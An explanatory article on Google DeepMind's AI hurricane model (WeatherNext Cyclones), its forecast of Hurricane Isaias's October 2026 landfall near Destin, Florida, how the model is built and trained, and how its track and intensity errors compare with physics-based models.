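# Google DeepMind's Forecast of Hurricane Isaias's Florida Landfall, October 2026

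## What happened in October 2026, and how are hurricanes forecast?

The Atlantic hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle, the strip of northwestern Florida along the Gulf coast, on the evening of 9 October 2026. Its centre came ashore near the resort town of Destin, in the western Panhandle. Forecasters had two kinds of computer model, which disagreed about where the storm would make landfall. Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), an article for the American broadcaster NPR, reports that conventional models, which calculate future weather from the laws of physics, at first predicted a landfall farther west, toward southeastern Louisiana. An AI model from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, predicted a landfall in the western Panhandle.

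Part of this account comes from *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), which the National Hurricane Center (NHC) issued some forty hours before landfall. The NHC is the US agency that issues official hurricane forecasts and warnings, and its forecasters explain the reasoning behind each forecast in a discussion. Discussion 7 put the physics-based models' tracks further west and the AI models' tracks further east. The official track relied on the DeepMind model and a blend of several models. The discussion gives no landfall point for either group. The statement that the DeepMind model had the right stretch of coast from the outset comes from Meszaros, writing on 26 October.

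### A short-lived storm in a quiet season

Isaias lasted three and a half days as a tropical cyclone, the general name for a rotating storm that draws its energy from warm seawater. It formed in the Bay of Campeche, the southwestern corner of the Gulf of Mexico. At 4 p.m. Central Daylight Time on Tuesday 6 October (21:00 UTC, the universal time that meteorologists use), the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) announced a depression with winds of 35 mph, drifting east about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi. NHC expected it to become a hurricane on Thursday and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday, and the storm kept close to that timetable. The landfall location was much less certain, and Klos (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*, gave NHC's first range as New Orleans to Panama City Beach, which are about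 250 miles apart.

The depression became Tropical Storm Isaias at 4 a.m. on 7 October (09:00 UTC), when the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) put its winds at 40 mph. That night an Air Force Reserve aircraft released a dropsonde into the storm's southwestern quadrant. Readings from the dropsonde, an instrument package that measures the air as it falls, led NHC to upgrade Isaias to a hurricane at 10:30 p.m. (03:30 UTC on 8 October). Accounts that date the season's first hurricane to 7 October use local time.

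Isaias then turned north and kept strengthening. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) reported winds of 120 mph at 7:20 a.m. on 9 October (12:20 UTC), when the storm was 240 miles south of Pensacola. That made it a Category 3 hurricane. It weakened during the day, and that evening another National Hurricane Center *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) put landfall at about 8:30 p.m. (01:30 UTC on 10 October), with winds of 105 mph. By early Saturday Isaias was no longer a hurricane, according to the Associated Press report in West Kentucky Star's *Isaias makes landfall near Destin as Category 2 hurricane*. The storm killed at least nine people in the United States.

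Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026. WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026) counted ten named storms that year, while an average season has fourteen named storms and seven hurricanes, and no earlier season's first hurricane had come so late in the satellite era. The previous low was two hurricanes, in 1982 and 2013, a government scientist told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

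The main cause was El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. In its *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), NHC's parent agency, described the season as typical of a very strong El Niño. El Niño tends to increase Atlantic wind shear, the change in wind speed or direction with height. Strong shear tilts young storms and pulls them apart. That September, a scientist told Scientific American (2026) that Atlantic storms that do form under such conditions often "stay weak and decay quickly".

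No hurricane reached the US mainland in 2025 (Axios, *Hurricane season is ending without a U.S. landfall. We got lucky*, 2025). Isaias was therefore the first to strike the country since Milton hit Florida exactly two years earlier, on 9 October 2024. Researchers had only one hurricane from 2026 on which to compare forecasting models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), NHC's yearly comparison of its forecasts with what the storms did, had five from the 2025 season.

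### Track, intensity and error

A hurricane forecast mainly predicts the storm's track, which is the path of its centre, and its intensity, which is its strength. Forecasters express intensity as the maximum sustained wind, which is the highest one-minute average wind speed anywhere in the storm at a height of ten metres. Gusts are higher than the sustained wind. As Isaias came ashore, a station near Santa Rosa Sound recorded a gust of 116 mph but a sustained wind of only 91 mph.

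NHC's 105 mph at landfall is an estimate for the whole storm, because there is rarely an instrument where the wind is strongest. Forecasters base the estimate on dropsondes, radar and other partial evidence. Early on 8 October, for example, radar on a NOAA aircraft measured winds of up to 80 knots at 500 metres, from which the forecaster estimated a surface intensity of 70 knots. The "observed" strength later used to grade forecasts therefore has some error.

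The intensity alone decides a storm's class. For hurricanes the classes are the five categories of the Saffir–Simpson scale:

| Class | Sustained wind, mph | Sustained wind, knots |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical depression | 38 or less | 33 or less |
| Tropical storm | 39–73 | 34–63 |
| Category 1 hurricane | 74–95 | 64–82 |
| Category 2 hurricane | 96–110 | 83–95 |
| Category 3 hurricane | 111–129 | 96–112 |
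| Category 4 hurricane | 130–156 | 113–136 |
| Category 5 hurricane | 157 or more | 137 or more |

A "major hurricane" is one of Category 3 or higher. Isaias had just reached Category 3 when Gilbert and Waxman (2026) reported on it in *Hurricane Isaias strengthens into Category 3 with evacuations underway on Gulf Coast*.

Forecasters measure wind speed in knots. One knot is one nautical mile per hour, and a nautical mile, about 1.15 ordinary miles or 1.85 kilometres, is the length of one sixtieth of a degree of latitude. NHC rounds wind speeds to the nearest five in either unit. The units are easy to confuse for Isaias because its peak wind was 105 knots (120 mph) and its landfall wind was 105 mph (90 knots).

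Lead time is the time from when a forecast is made to the moment it applies to. NHC measures it from the start of the forecast cycle, a little before it publishes. Discussion 7 came out at 09:00 UTC on 8 October, but its "12-hour" position is for 18:00 UTC, nine hours later, because the cycle began with weather conditions at 06:00. Errors generally grow with lead time, so a comparison between two models means little unless their forecasts have the same lead time.

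Track error is the distance between the forecast and the observed position of the centre at the same moment. Over short distances one can compute it, in nautical miles, from the differences in latitude and longitude in degrees:

track error ≈ 60 × √[(latitude difference)² + (cos(latitude) × longitude difference)²]

The formula includes a cosine because lines of longitude get closer together toward the poles. NHC placed the landfall at 30.4°N, 86.5°W. A forecast that placed the centre one degree too far west at that moment would have had a track error of about 52 nautical miles (60 ordinary miles) and would have put the landfall close to the Alabama state line.

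That distance combines two kinds of error. A forecast can put the storm on the right path but too early or too late (an along-track error), or it can put the path too far to one side (a cross-track error). Isaias was moving at 19 mph when it reached the coast, so a forecast with a perfect path that ran three hours slow would be off by 57 miles and still have the right landfall location. Discussion 7 describes the split between the physics-based and AI models as "across-track differences". Cross-track errors matter more to people on the shore because they change which places get the worst of the storm. In the northern hemisphere, the strongest winds and highest surge are usually to the right of the storm's path, which for a hurricane heading north means the coast east of the centre.

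### How a physics-based model works

A physics-based model needs a starting point: the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind throughout the atmosphere. Nobody has measurements of all that. Satellites, balloons, ships, buoys and aircraft sample the air unevenly and with errors, and over open water there may be little near a storm besides satellite data and what reconnaissance flights bring back. Weather centres therefore begin with a forecast they already have, typically one from about six hours before, and correct it with the new observations. This procedure is data assimilation. For one quantity at one place, the standard correction is

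best estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = F² / (F² + O²)

where F is the typical error of the short forecast and O the typical error of the instrument. Suppose the forecast gives 20°C and is usually off by 2 degrees, while a thermometer reads 23°C and is usually off by 1. Then K is 4/5 and the best estimate is 22.4°C, nearer to the more reliable number. Operational systems solve a far larger version of this problem, with millions of quantities at once. They also use the statistical relations between those quantities, so that a dropsonde's wind reading adjusts the estimated wind and pressure at neighbouring points too.

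The model then carries this estimate forward on a three-dimensional grid. At each grid point it computes how fast every quantity is changing. Newton's second law gives the acceleration of the air: differences in pressure push it, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and friction slows it near the ground. Other equations keep the accounts of mass, heat and water, including the heat that vapour gives off when it condenses into cloud, which is what powers a hurricane. In the simplest scheme,

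next state = present state + rate of change × length of the time step

and the next state becomes the input for another round. (Operational models use more elaborate schemes that stay stable over longer steps.) With steps of seven and a half minutes, a five-day forecast takes 960 rounds. At the end a separate program searches each computed state for the storm's low-pressure centre and joins the positions into a track.

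Two global models of this type come up in nearly every discussion of an Atlantic hurricane. NOAA runs the American one, the Global Forecast System (GFS). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation based in Britain, runs the other, which forecasters often call "the European model". The two solve much the same physics, but they differ in their data assimilation, grids and approximations, and can forecast different paths for the same storm. ECMWF now runs an AI model as well, so "ECMWF" can refer to either one. Meszaros lists that AI model and DeepMind's as the two that have proved most accurate so far.

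The grid points in both physics-based models are roughly ten kilometres apart. This is fine enough to represent the large areas of high and low pressure whose winds carry a hurricane along and largely determine its track, but too coarse for much of what determines its intensity. The strongest winds blow in the eyewall, a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye, which the grid blurs. Aircraft crews found on 8 October that Isaias's eyewall kept appearing and disappearing from one pass to the next. Individual clouds are even smaller, so the models use simplified formulas to represent only their combined effect. NOAA therefore also runs physics-based models specifically for hurricanes, with a much finer grid around the storm. Because track and intensity are such different problems, a model can forecast one well and the other poorly.

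### Ensembles and blends

A single run of a model gives one track but doesn't show how reliable it is. The atmosphere is chaotic. In the early 1960s, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that two simulations with almost identical starting values drifted apart until they had nothing in common. Data assimilation always leaves some error in the starting state, so weather centres run an ensemble, repeating the forecast many times with slightly different starting states and often with small changes to the model's approximations. The American global ensemble has about 30 runs, called members, and the European has about 50.

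The more the ensemble members spread apart, the more sensitive the forecast is to the kinds of error the centre has varied. On 6 October, when Isaias was still a depression, Klos pointed out that the ensemble tracks did not yet agree and advised people from the Louisiana coast to Florida's Big Bend, where the Panhandle meets the peninsula, to watch for changes.

Forecasters often reduce an ensemble to its mean, the average of its members' positions. Averaging cancels some of the members' individual errors, so over many forecasts the mean is usually more accurate than a single member. The mean can mislead when the members split into two groups, because it may then fall between them, on a path that hardly any member predicts. All the members also share one model's faults, so they can all be wrong in the same way. For Isaias, the important disagreement was between different kinds of model, and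 the spread within any one ensemble could have been narrow despite it.

NHC usually guards against this by combining models that have different faults. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters "use that blend of the best models", both physics-based and AI. People still decide what goes into the official forecast, which NHC updates every six hours.

An AI weather model replaces the middle of this process with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers tune these values on records of past weather until the program predicts well what came next. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, says the model is "not leaning on the governing equations of the atmosphere". It still needs an estimate of the present atmosphere to start from, which generally comes from the same data assimilation that physics-based models use.

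## How does Google DeepMind's hurricane model work?

The DeepMind model forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. At each step, it also estimates the position, strength and wind extent of any tropical cyclones. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) introduced the underlying method, called the functional generative network (FGN). *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, described the version that also forecasts cyclones. Several employees of NHC, which uses the forecasts, co-wrote that paper. *Nature* also published the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies as a *Peer Review File* (2026), which explains many of the design choices.

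### From one weather map to the next

The model starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, one for the present and one from six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing. Both come from ECMWF's data assimilation, which produces a new estimate of the atmosphere's state every six hours.

Each snapshot is a grid of about a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart (28 kilometres at the equator). It contains the temperature, humidity, wind in three directions and geopotential (a measure of how high each pressure level lies) at 13 levels of the atmosphere. For the surface, it contains air temperature, wind, pressure and sea temperature. The network also receives fixed maps of terrain and coastline, the local time of day and the time of year. It outputs the snapshot's quantities six hours later, plus rainfall, for a total of 84 values at every grid point,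 or about 87 million numbers per step.

The network moves the data from the grid onto a mesh of points spread almost evenly over the globe, unlike those on a latitude–longitude grid, which crowd together near the poles. The mesh has 40,962 points, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the developer kashif's documentation for an adapted copy of the released model. Twenty-four processing layers then update the values at each mesh point using those at points up to 32 mesh links away, or roughly 3,500 kilometres. A high-pressure area in the mid-Atlantic can therefore affect the forecast for the Gulf of Mexico within a single step. The last part of the network returns the result to the grid. The whole network has about 180 million adjustable values.

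To forecast further ahead, the program discards the older snapshot, treats its own forecast as the newest one and runs the network again. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, while a physics-based model with steps of seven and a half minutes needs 960. The longest forecasts cover 15 days and take 60 steps.

Because the model forecasts in six-hour steps, a storm can make landfall between two forecast positions. A run started at 06:00 UTC on 8 October would give Isaias's position at 00:00 and 06:00 UTC on 10 October, but not at 01:30, when the storm came ashore. At its landfall speed, Isaias would cover about 114 miles in six hours. Getting a landfall point from the model requires drawing a line between two forecast positions and finding where it crosses the coast.

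### How a storm comes out of the grid

A conventional tracker is a separate program that finds a storm's centre in a global forecast and takes the strongest wind nearby as the storm's strength. On a grid this coarse, that wind is usually weaker than the storm's actual peak wind. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues at ECMWF describe a "persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength" among AI weather models in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026).

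DeepMind's team got round this by training the network to predict storm maps alongside the weather maps. One storm map marks the centre of each cyclone with a smooth bump, about 120 kilometres in scale, and is close to zero elsewhere. The others give the storm's maximum sustained wind, its central pressure, the distance from its centre to the strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each of four quadrants. The value at any point on the wind map is the maximum sustained wind a storm would have if its centre were there. Training ignores points on these maps that are far from a storm.

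DeepMind's own tracker turns the maps back into a forecast track. It starts at the storm's reported position and, at each step, moves to the bump nearest the storm's last position. It then reads the wind and other properties at the new centre from the surrounding grid points. If the bump becomes too faint, the tracker treats the cyclone as over in that forecast.

The model therefore infers the forecast wind speed from the weather around the storm and does not simulate an eyewall. One reviewer pointed out that the storm values never feed back into the weather maps, and argued that the system was best seen as a global weather model with a diagnostic tool attached. The authors agreed that there is no such feedback while the model is forecasting. The network also does not receive the storm's observed strength as an input, so NHC's estimate of 70 knots for Isaias early on 8 October could affect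 its calculation only to the extent that ECMWF's snapshots reflected the same observations. The authors said they left such figures out because storm reports issued in real time have different errors from the revised records on which they trained the network.

The model estimates hurricane intensity well on a 28-kilometre grid, although forecasters had long regarded very fine grids as the main route to good intensity forecasts. *WeatherNext* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the *Nature* paper, calls how the model does this an open research question.

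### What the model learned from

Most of the training data comes from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF fed decades of observations through one fixed version of its physics-based model, which filled the gaps to produce a complete, consistent record. DeepMind used the years from 1979 to January 2018, at six-hour intervals. ERA5 is not available in real time, so the last part of the training uses the starting states of ECMWF's daily forecasts from 2016 onwards, which are the same kind of data the model receives in operation.

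The storm data comes from IBTrACS, the International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship. It collects "best tracks", the positions, winds and sizes that forecasting agencies settle on after reviewing all the evidence about a storm. Agencies average sustained wind over different periods, some over ten minutes, so DeepMind took its main figures from the US agencies, which use one minute for every ocean.

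Neither source would have been enough on its own. The archive holds fewer than 5,000 storms, too few to teach a network how the atmosphere moves. ERA5 and ECMWF's other weather data come to nearly 20 terabytes, but the storms in them are too weak because ERA5's grid spacing is 31 kilometres. In Google's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, lead author Ferran Alet says cyclones are "so sparse and intense in terms of wind speed and vorticity" that the team had to change its training method.

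In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Alet and colleagues applied the same conventional tracker to two versions of the model, one trained with the storm archive and one without. The archive improved the tracks slightly, but only at lead times of more than five days, and barely changed the intensity errors. Replacing the conventional tracker with the learned storm maps improved intensity forecasts at all lead times. It also improved tracks slightly at short lead times, because the maps can place a storm's centre between grid points.

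The archive of earlier hurricanes mainly helps in forecasting a storm's strength, while most of the skill in forecasting its track comes from ordinary weather data. Isaias took a little over three days to go from depression to landfall. On this evidence, the forecast of where it would come ashore probably depended much more on forty years of reconstructed weather than on the hurricane archive.

The team trains the network in stages of increasing difficulty. The network first learns to predict weather alone on a coarse one-degree grid, then on a quarter-degree grid. A short stage then adjusts only the storm outputs before the team trains everything together. Because storms cover so little of the map, the team gives extra weight to errors in their position, wind and pressure. In the final stage, the network runs up to eight steps in a row and the team trains it on the errors at every step,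 because a network that has only started from real weather may do poorly when it starts from its own imperfect forecasts.

### Four networks and 32 random numbers

This process produces a single forecast. To make an ensemble, DeepMind varies the network from member to member. Every member starts from the same two snapshots, unlike in the physics-based centres' ensembles.

For each member, at each step, the program draws 32 random numbers from a bell curve. They enter the network through its normalisation layers, which bring intermediate values to a common scale as they pass from one layer to the next:

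adjusted value = scale × normalised value + offset

The scale and offset stay fixed after training in an ordinary network, but in an FGN they depend on the 32 random numbers, so each draw produces a slightly different network. The same scale and offset apply at every point on the globe, so each draw changes the rule for the whole map at once. One draw might give slightly stronger high pressure over the western Atlantic, with matching winds and a hurricane track a little farther west. Physics-based ensembles do something similar when they vary the formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes.

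The random numbers represent what the two snapshots leave undetermined about the next six hours. The network itself is another source of uncertainty, because training again on the same data would produce a somewhat different one. DeepMind therefore trains four networks, each from different random starting values, and takes an equal or nearly equal share of members from each. The team told reviewers that it had informally tried more than four networks and seen no significant gain. The starting values can matter a good deal. While testing the 2025 version, the team found that one network produced unstable forecasts and replaced it with one trained from different values.

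A weakness of this design is that every member inherits the errors in ECMWF's snapshots. Training compensates for this on average by widening the ensemble to match the usual forecast errors from all causes. But the ensemble probably doesn't widen by an extra amount on days when the starting state is unusually poor, for example because few aircraft have flown into a young storm.

### The training score

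During training, the program needs a number that says how good a set of random forecasts was. DeepMind uses the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the observed value, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over many draws. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the observed value. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so if two forecasts have the same first term, the one with more spread scores better.

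Suppose the forecast gives a storm equal chances of having winds of 40 and 60 knots, and the observed wind is 50. Every draw is 10 knots off, so the first term is 10. Two draws are identical half of the time and 20 knots apart the other half, so they differ by 10 on average, and half of that is 5. The score is 10 − 5 = 5. A forecast of 40 knots with certainty is also 10 knots off, but it has no spread to subtract and scores 10. (A forecast of 50 with certainty would have scored a perfect 0.)

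On average, the score is lowest for a forecast that gives the true odds. If storms in some situation end up at 40 knots half the time and 60 knots the other half, a forecast with those odds scores 5 in either case, while a forecast of 50 with certainty always scores 10. Developers trained many earlier AI weather models to minimize squared error, which favors the forecast of 50 instead. That forecast has an average squared error of 100, compared with 200 for a random pick between 40 and 60. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and averaging several possible hurricanes produces a storm that is too broad and weak.

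In practice the network makes only two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each training example:

score = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

In the case above, half of all pairs have one 40 and one 60 and score 0, while the other half have two equal values and score 10. The average is again 5, so the scores are right over many examples even though each is very rough. The authors used two forecasts per example, the smallest number that works, because they preferred to spend computing power on more examples of weather than on more forecasts of each.

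### Why single-point scores can still give coherent storms

DeepMind computes the CRPS separately for every variable at every grid point and then takes a weighted average. That average doesn't measure whether the forecasts at different points are consistent with each other. For example, suppose a storm is equally likely to hit New Orleans or Destin, but won't hit both. A model that generated each city's outcome independently would give both the correct 50% chance and get the best possible score at each. But a quarter of its ensemble members would have a hurricane in both cities, and another quarter would have one in neither.

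Alet and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that training on single points does not, in general, ensure that a model's points vary together realistically. They suggest it works in an FGN because the network has no separate source of randomness for each point. Within one step, the same 32 random numbers produce the variation in all 87 million output values, through the same adjustments everywhere. The easiest way to score well at all points at once is then probably to reproduce how the points vary together in real weather. They offer this explanation as speculation, and the case for the training method rests on tests.

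One test scored forecasts of averages and maximums over areas between 120 and 3,828 kilometres across. A model that varied its forecast independently at each point would fail this test, because the highs and lows would cancel out and leave the area averages with too little variation. The FGN did better than GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model, in 99.9% of the comparisons of averages and 99% of those of maximums. GenCast was a demanding comparison because DeepMind had trained it explicitly on whole maps. A smaller FGN without multiple networks or multi-step training still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so the coherence does not depend on those features.

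In the test most relevant to hurricanes, which came out of peer review, a conventional tracker run on the forecast weather maps found nearly the same storm positions as those on the learned storm maps. The tracker identifies a storm only where a pressure minimum has a core of warm air above it and both persist from one step to the next. The forecast weather must therefore contain something with the structure of a tropical cyclone.

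A reviewer worried that forecasts that scored well at each point could still distort the circulation or drift away from realistic weather over a long run. The researchers reported stable forecasts out to 15 days and added tests over areas to the paper, but they left others to investigate fully why the method works. Some high-altitude humidity forecasts have a visible flaw, a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's mesh. The 2025 paper also suggests that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few.

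### Ensemble size and running cost

An FGN takes about a minute to produce one ensemble member's 15-day forecast on a single TPU, a chip that Google designs for neural networks. GenCast, a diffusion model, takes eight times as long. For every forecast step, it starts with random noise and refines it into a weather map through about 40 passes of the network, while an FGN needs only one pass.

Ensemble members do not depend on one another, so many chips can produce them at the same time. For the standard ensemble, 64 chips produce 16 members from each of the four networks, and the program keeps 50 of the 64. For the large ensemble, 256 chips add 240 more from each network, and the program keeps 1,000 of the resulting 1,024. At a minute per member, the additional 960 take about four minutes. Training takes much more computing, reportedly about four days and 560 chip-days for each network, or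 about 2,240 chip-days for all four.

DeepMind ran 50 members per forecast in 2025 and announced 1,000 for the 2026 season. The extra members are mostly useful for rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of intensifying explosively, an ensemble of 50 will include no examples of it about 60% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 should include about ten. The extra members improve the average track much less. If the members' landfall points typically lie 70 miles from their average, the average of 50 members will usually be within about 10 miles of the average of an unlimited number.

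### Names, versions and the model behind the Isaias forecast

The model has gone by several names:

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Weather Lab | Google's public website for its weather and cyclone forecasts |
| FGN | The method: several networks, each varied by random numbers |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | The cyclone model in the *Nature* paper, called CycloneCast in an early draft |
| FNV3 | The public label for that model's live forecasts in 2025 |
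| GDMI | NHC's processed version of the model's average forecast |
| WeatherNext 2 | A closely related general weather model, in operation since October 2025 |
| WeatherNext 3 | A newer global weather model, launched in August 2026 |

Google DeepMind (2025) launched Weather Lab on 12 June 2025 with the cyclone model as its main feature. The network stayed the same throughout that season, but the team replaced the tracker on 25 September. The first tracker had smoothed the storm properties by averaging them over an area around the centre. The new one noticeably improved the forecasts of intensity and greatly improved those of storm size. The link between FNV3, GDMI and WeatherNext Cyclones comes from kashif's documentation. WeatherNext 2 has the same architecture as WeatherNext Cyclones, but it was trained separately and also predicts the wind at 100 metres, roughly the height of a wind turbine.

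The launch of WeatherNext 3 makes it harder to tell which model NHC was using in October. Google's *Release notes* give the launch date as 31 August 2026, five weeks before Isaias formed, and describe an ensemble of 64 members with a new forecast every hour. Unlike the earlier models, WeatherNext 3 draws directly on raw satellite images, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, and it predicts some surface conditions at resolutions as fine as five kilometres.

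The Isaias forecast probably came from WeatherNext Cyclones, not WeatherNext 3. In September 2026, Google's guide to Weather Lab listed WeatherNext Cyclones for cyclone tracks and WeatherNext 3 only for global maps of temperature, rain, wind and pressure. DeepMind's announcement in August also presented WeatherNext Cyclones as the hurricane model and said that DeepMind's work with NHC was continuing. This is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the guide describes a public website and not the data that Google sends to NHC. It is less certain whether GDMI averaged 50 members or 1,000 during Isaias, but the difference would have been small for an average track.

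### The open release

On 6 August 2026, two months before Isaias, DeepMind published the code and the trained values ("weights") of WeatherNext Cyclones and WeatherNext 2. The reviewers had pushed for this after the first submission included only part of the code. One warned that only DeepMind and NHC might be able to use the method. Google allows anyone to use and adapt the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and the weights under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution.

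According to kashif, running a single member of the full model takes about 50 gigabytes of memory, and one six-hour step took 96 seconds on an ordinary processor, or about half an hour for a five-day forecast. DeepMind also released a small version with a one-degree grid that runs free in a web browser through Google's Colab, but DeepMind describes it as a demonstration that does not match the full model's skill.

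An outside researcher with ECMWF's starting data could use the released weights to forecast Isaias again, but perhaps not with the networks that ran in October. The most recent WeatherNext Cyclones weights that kashif lists are for the 2025 season and were trained on data ending in 2024. DeepMind retrained the model for each new year in its published tests, and if it did so again before the 2026 season, the Isaias forecast came from newer networks. The original forecasts are easier to get, because Weather Lab offers past cyclone tracks for download, including those of individual ensemble members.

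## How good was the model's record before Isaias?

When Isaias formed on 6 October 2026, the DeepMind model had been making live forecasts for nearly sixteen months. In the 2025 season, its average track error was the lowest of any individual model in NHC's comparison at every lead time, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Its track forecasts were also more accurate than NHC's official ones at most lead times. Its intensity forecasts were good but stood out less. It had never forecast a US hurricane landfall live, because there had been none since its launch.

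### Same storms, same deadlines

Some storms are much harder to forecast than others, so a model's average error depends heavily on which forecasts it includes. Suppose one model misses by an average of 50 nautical miles on an easy storm and 150 on a hard one. A second model misses by an average of 70 on the easy storm and was out of service for the hard one. If each storm has the same number of forecasts, the first model's average error is 100 nautical miles and the second's is 70, even though the first was more accurate on the only storm they both forecast.

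Cangialosi and colleagues publish only "homogeneous" comparisons, which score every model on the same forecast times. The DeepMind model wasn't available at the start of the 2025 season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern Pacific storms for every model.

The models also have to meet the same deadline. NHC publishes a forecast three hours after each cycle begins, but the GFS run that starts at 12:00 UTC is not ready until about 16:00, an hour too late. Forecasters instead use a run from six or twelve hours earlier, which a program adjusts to match the storm's current position and strength. NHC scores the adjusted versions because those are the ones its forecasters could use.

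To compare seasons with different storms, NHC also calculates skill:

skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline for track is a simple statistical forecast based on the storm's recent motion and how past storms moved. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its three-day forecasts were off by an average of 294 nautical miles. Against that baseline, skill works out to 77% for the DeepMind model, 72% for the official forecast and 56% for the GFS.

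Alet and colleagues used much the same rules in the *Nature* paper. They counted a forecast for a given time only if the storm existed then and every model in the comparison still had a cyclone. One of the paper's reviewers objected that this favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but do well on the few they predict, and asked for each system's hit rate. The objection is fair, since the rule would hide a model's tendency to end storms too early. Alet and colleagues also tested track and wind probabilities using all of each model's forecasts, and in those tests too the DeepMind model was more useful than the European ensemble at many lead times.

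Another reviewer thought it unfair to compare an ensemble's average with a single run of a physics-based model. The authors agreed that averages have a built-in advantage but replied that forecasters use them this way every day. NHC's 2025 figures for the Atlantic show roughly how much averaging helps. The three-day track error was 129 nautical miles for the single GFS run, 100 for the average of the American ensemble, and 67 for the DeepMind average, so averaging explains only part of DeepMind's lead.

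### The test on 2023 and 2024 storms

The *Nature* paper's main test used tropical cyclones from 2023 and 2024, which were not in the networks' training data. Alet and colleagues compared the DeepMind model's track forecasts mainly with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The DeepMind model could forecast 27 hours further ahead than the ensemble before its average track error reached 300 kilometres. Measured as a difference in error, the gain was about 100 kilometres.

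Results like this are behind Google DeepMind's claim that its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The claim concerns accuracy and does not mean that warnings go out a day sooner. The comparison is also with another model, whereas the public gets a forecast that NHC puts together from many models. And 300 kilometres is 162 nautical miles, which was NHC's average error at five days in the 2025 Atlantic season, so the 27-hour figure describes long-range forecasts. Isaias lasted only three and a half days.

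Google DeepMind also equates the gain with a decade of progress. By the same measure, the European ensemble, run by ECMWF, improved by about 22 hours between 2005–2014 and 2015–2024. The DeepMind model still depends on ECMWF's data, so it has not replaced that decade of work.

For intensity, the researchers measured progress against HWRF, NOAA's long-running fine-grid hurricane model. The DeepMind model's average error reached 15 knots at a lead time 40 hours longer than HWRF's, while HWRF's own improvement over a decade was about 31 hours. The comparison was closer with the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), NOAA's newer and stronger hurricane model. The DeepMind model had the lower average intensity error at almost all lead times, but when the researchers mapped the results by location, HAFS was ahead more often on intensity than on track.

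Testing on past storms was easier than forecasting live because DeepMind's tracker started from the revised positions in the storm archive rather than the positions estimated at the time, which it uses in live forecasting. But the researchers put the DeepMind model at a disadvantage by assuming that forecasters get the European ensemble after six hours, when they usually wait twelve. One reviewer independently evaluated the live forecasts and found that they still gave better probabilities for intensity and rapid intensification than existing models did.

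### The 2025 season

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, produced the first widely reported figures for the whole season. According to heise online's *AI beats meteorologists*, he found an average five-day track error of about 165 nautical miles for the DeepMind model and 360 for the GFS. Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means* (2025) called the analysis preliminary, but NHC's final figures, from March 2026, were close to his, at 173 and 362.

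Those two numbers make the model look better than a full comparison does, because the GFS had the largest five-day error of any weather model in NHC's table. That error was so large partly because the GFS predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn away from Jamaica too soon. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by Michael Lowry, reports that the storm raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% at four to seven days. Without Melissa, its five-day average would have been about 280 to 300 nautical miles.

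The table shows the average Atlantic track errors, in nautical miles, that Cangialosi and colleagues reported. HCCA, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach, combines several models, weighting them by past performance and correcting their usual biases. The European column is for ECMWF's physics-based model.

| Lead time, hours | DeepMind model | Official forecast | HCCA | European | GFS | Number of forecasts |
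|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 26.8 | 193 |
| 24 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 37.8 | 46.0 | 170 |
| 36 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 | 53.0 | 64.3 | 155 |
| 48 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 78.9 | 135 |
| 60 | 50.8 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 117 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 87.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 | 103 |
| 96 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 118.4 | 126.2 | 221.3 | 78 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 162.4 | 174.5 | 362.3 | 59 |

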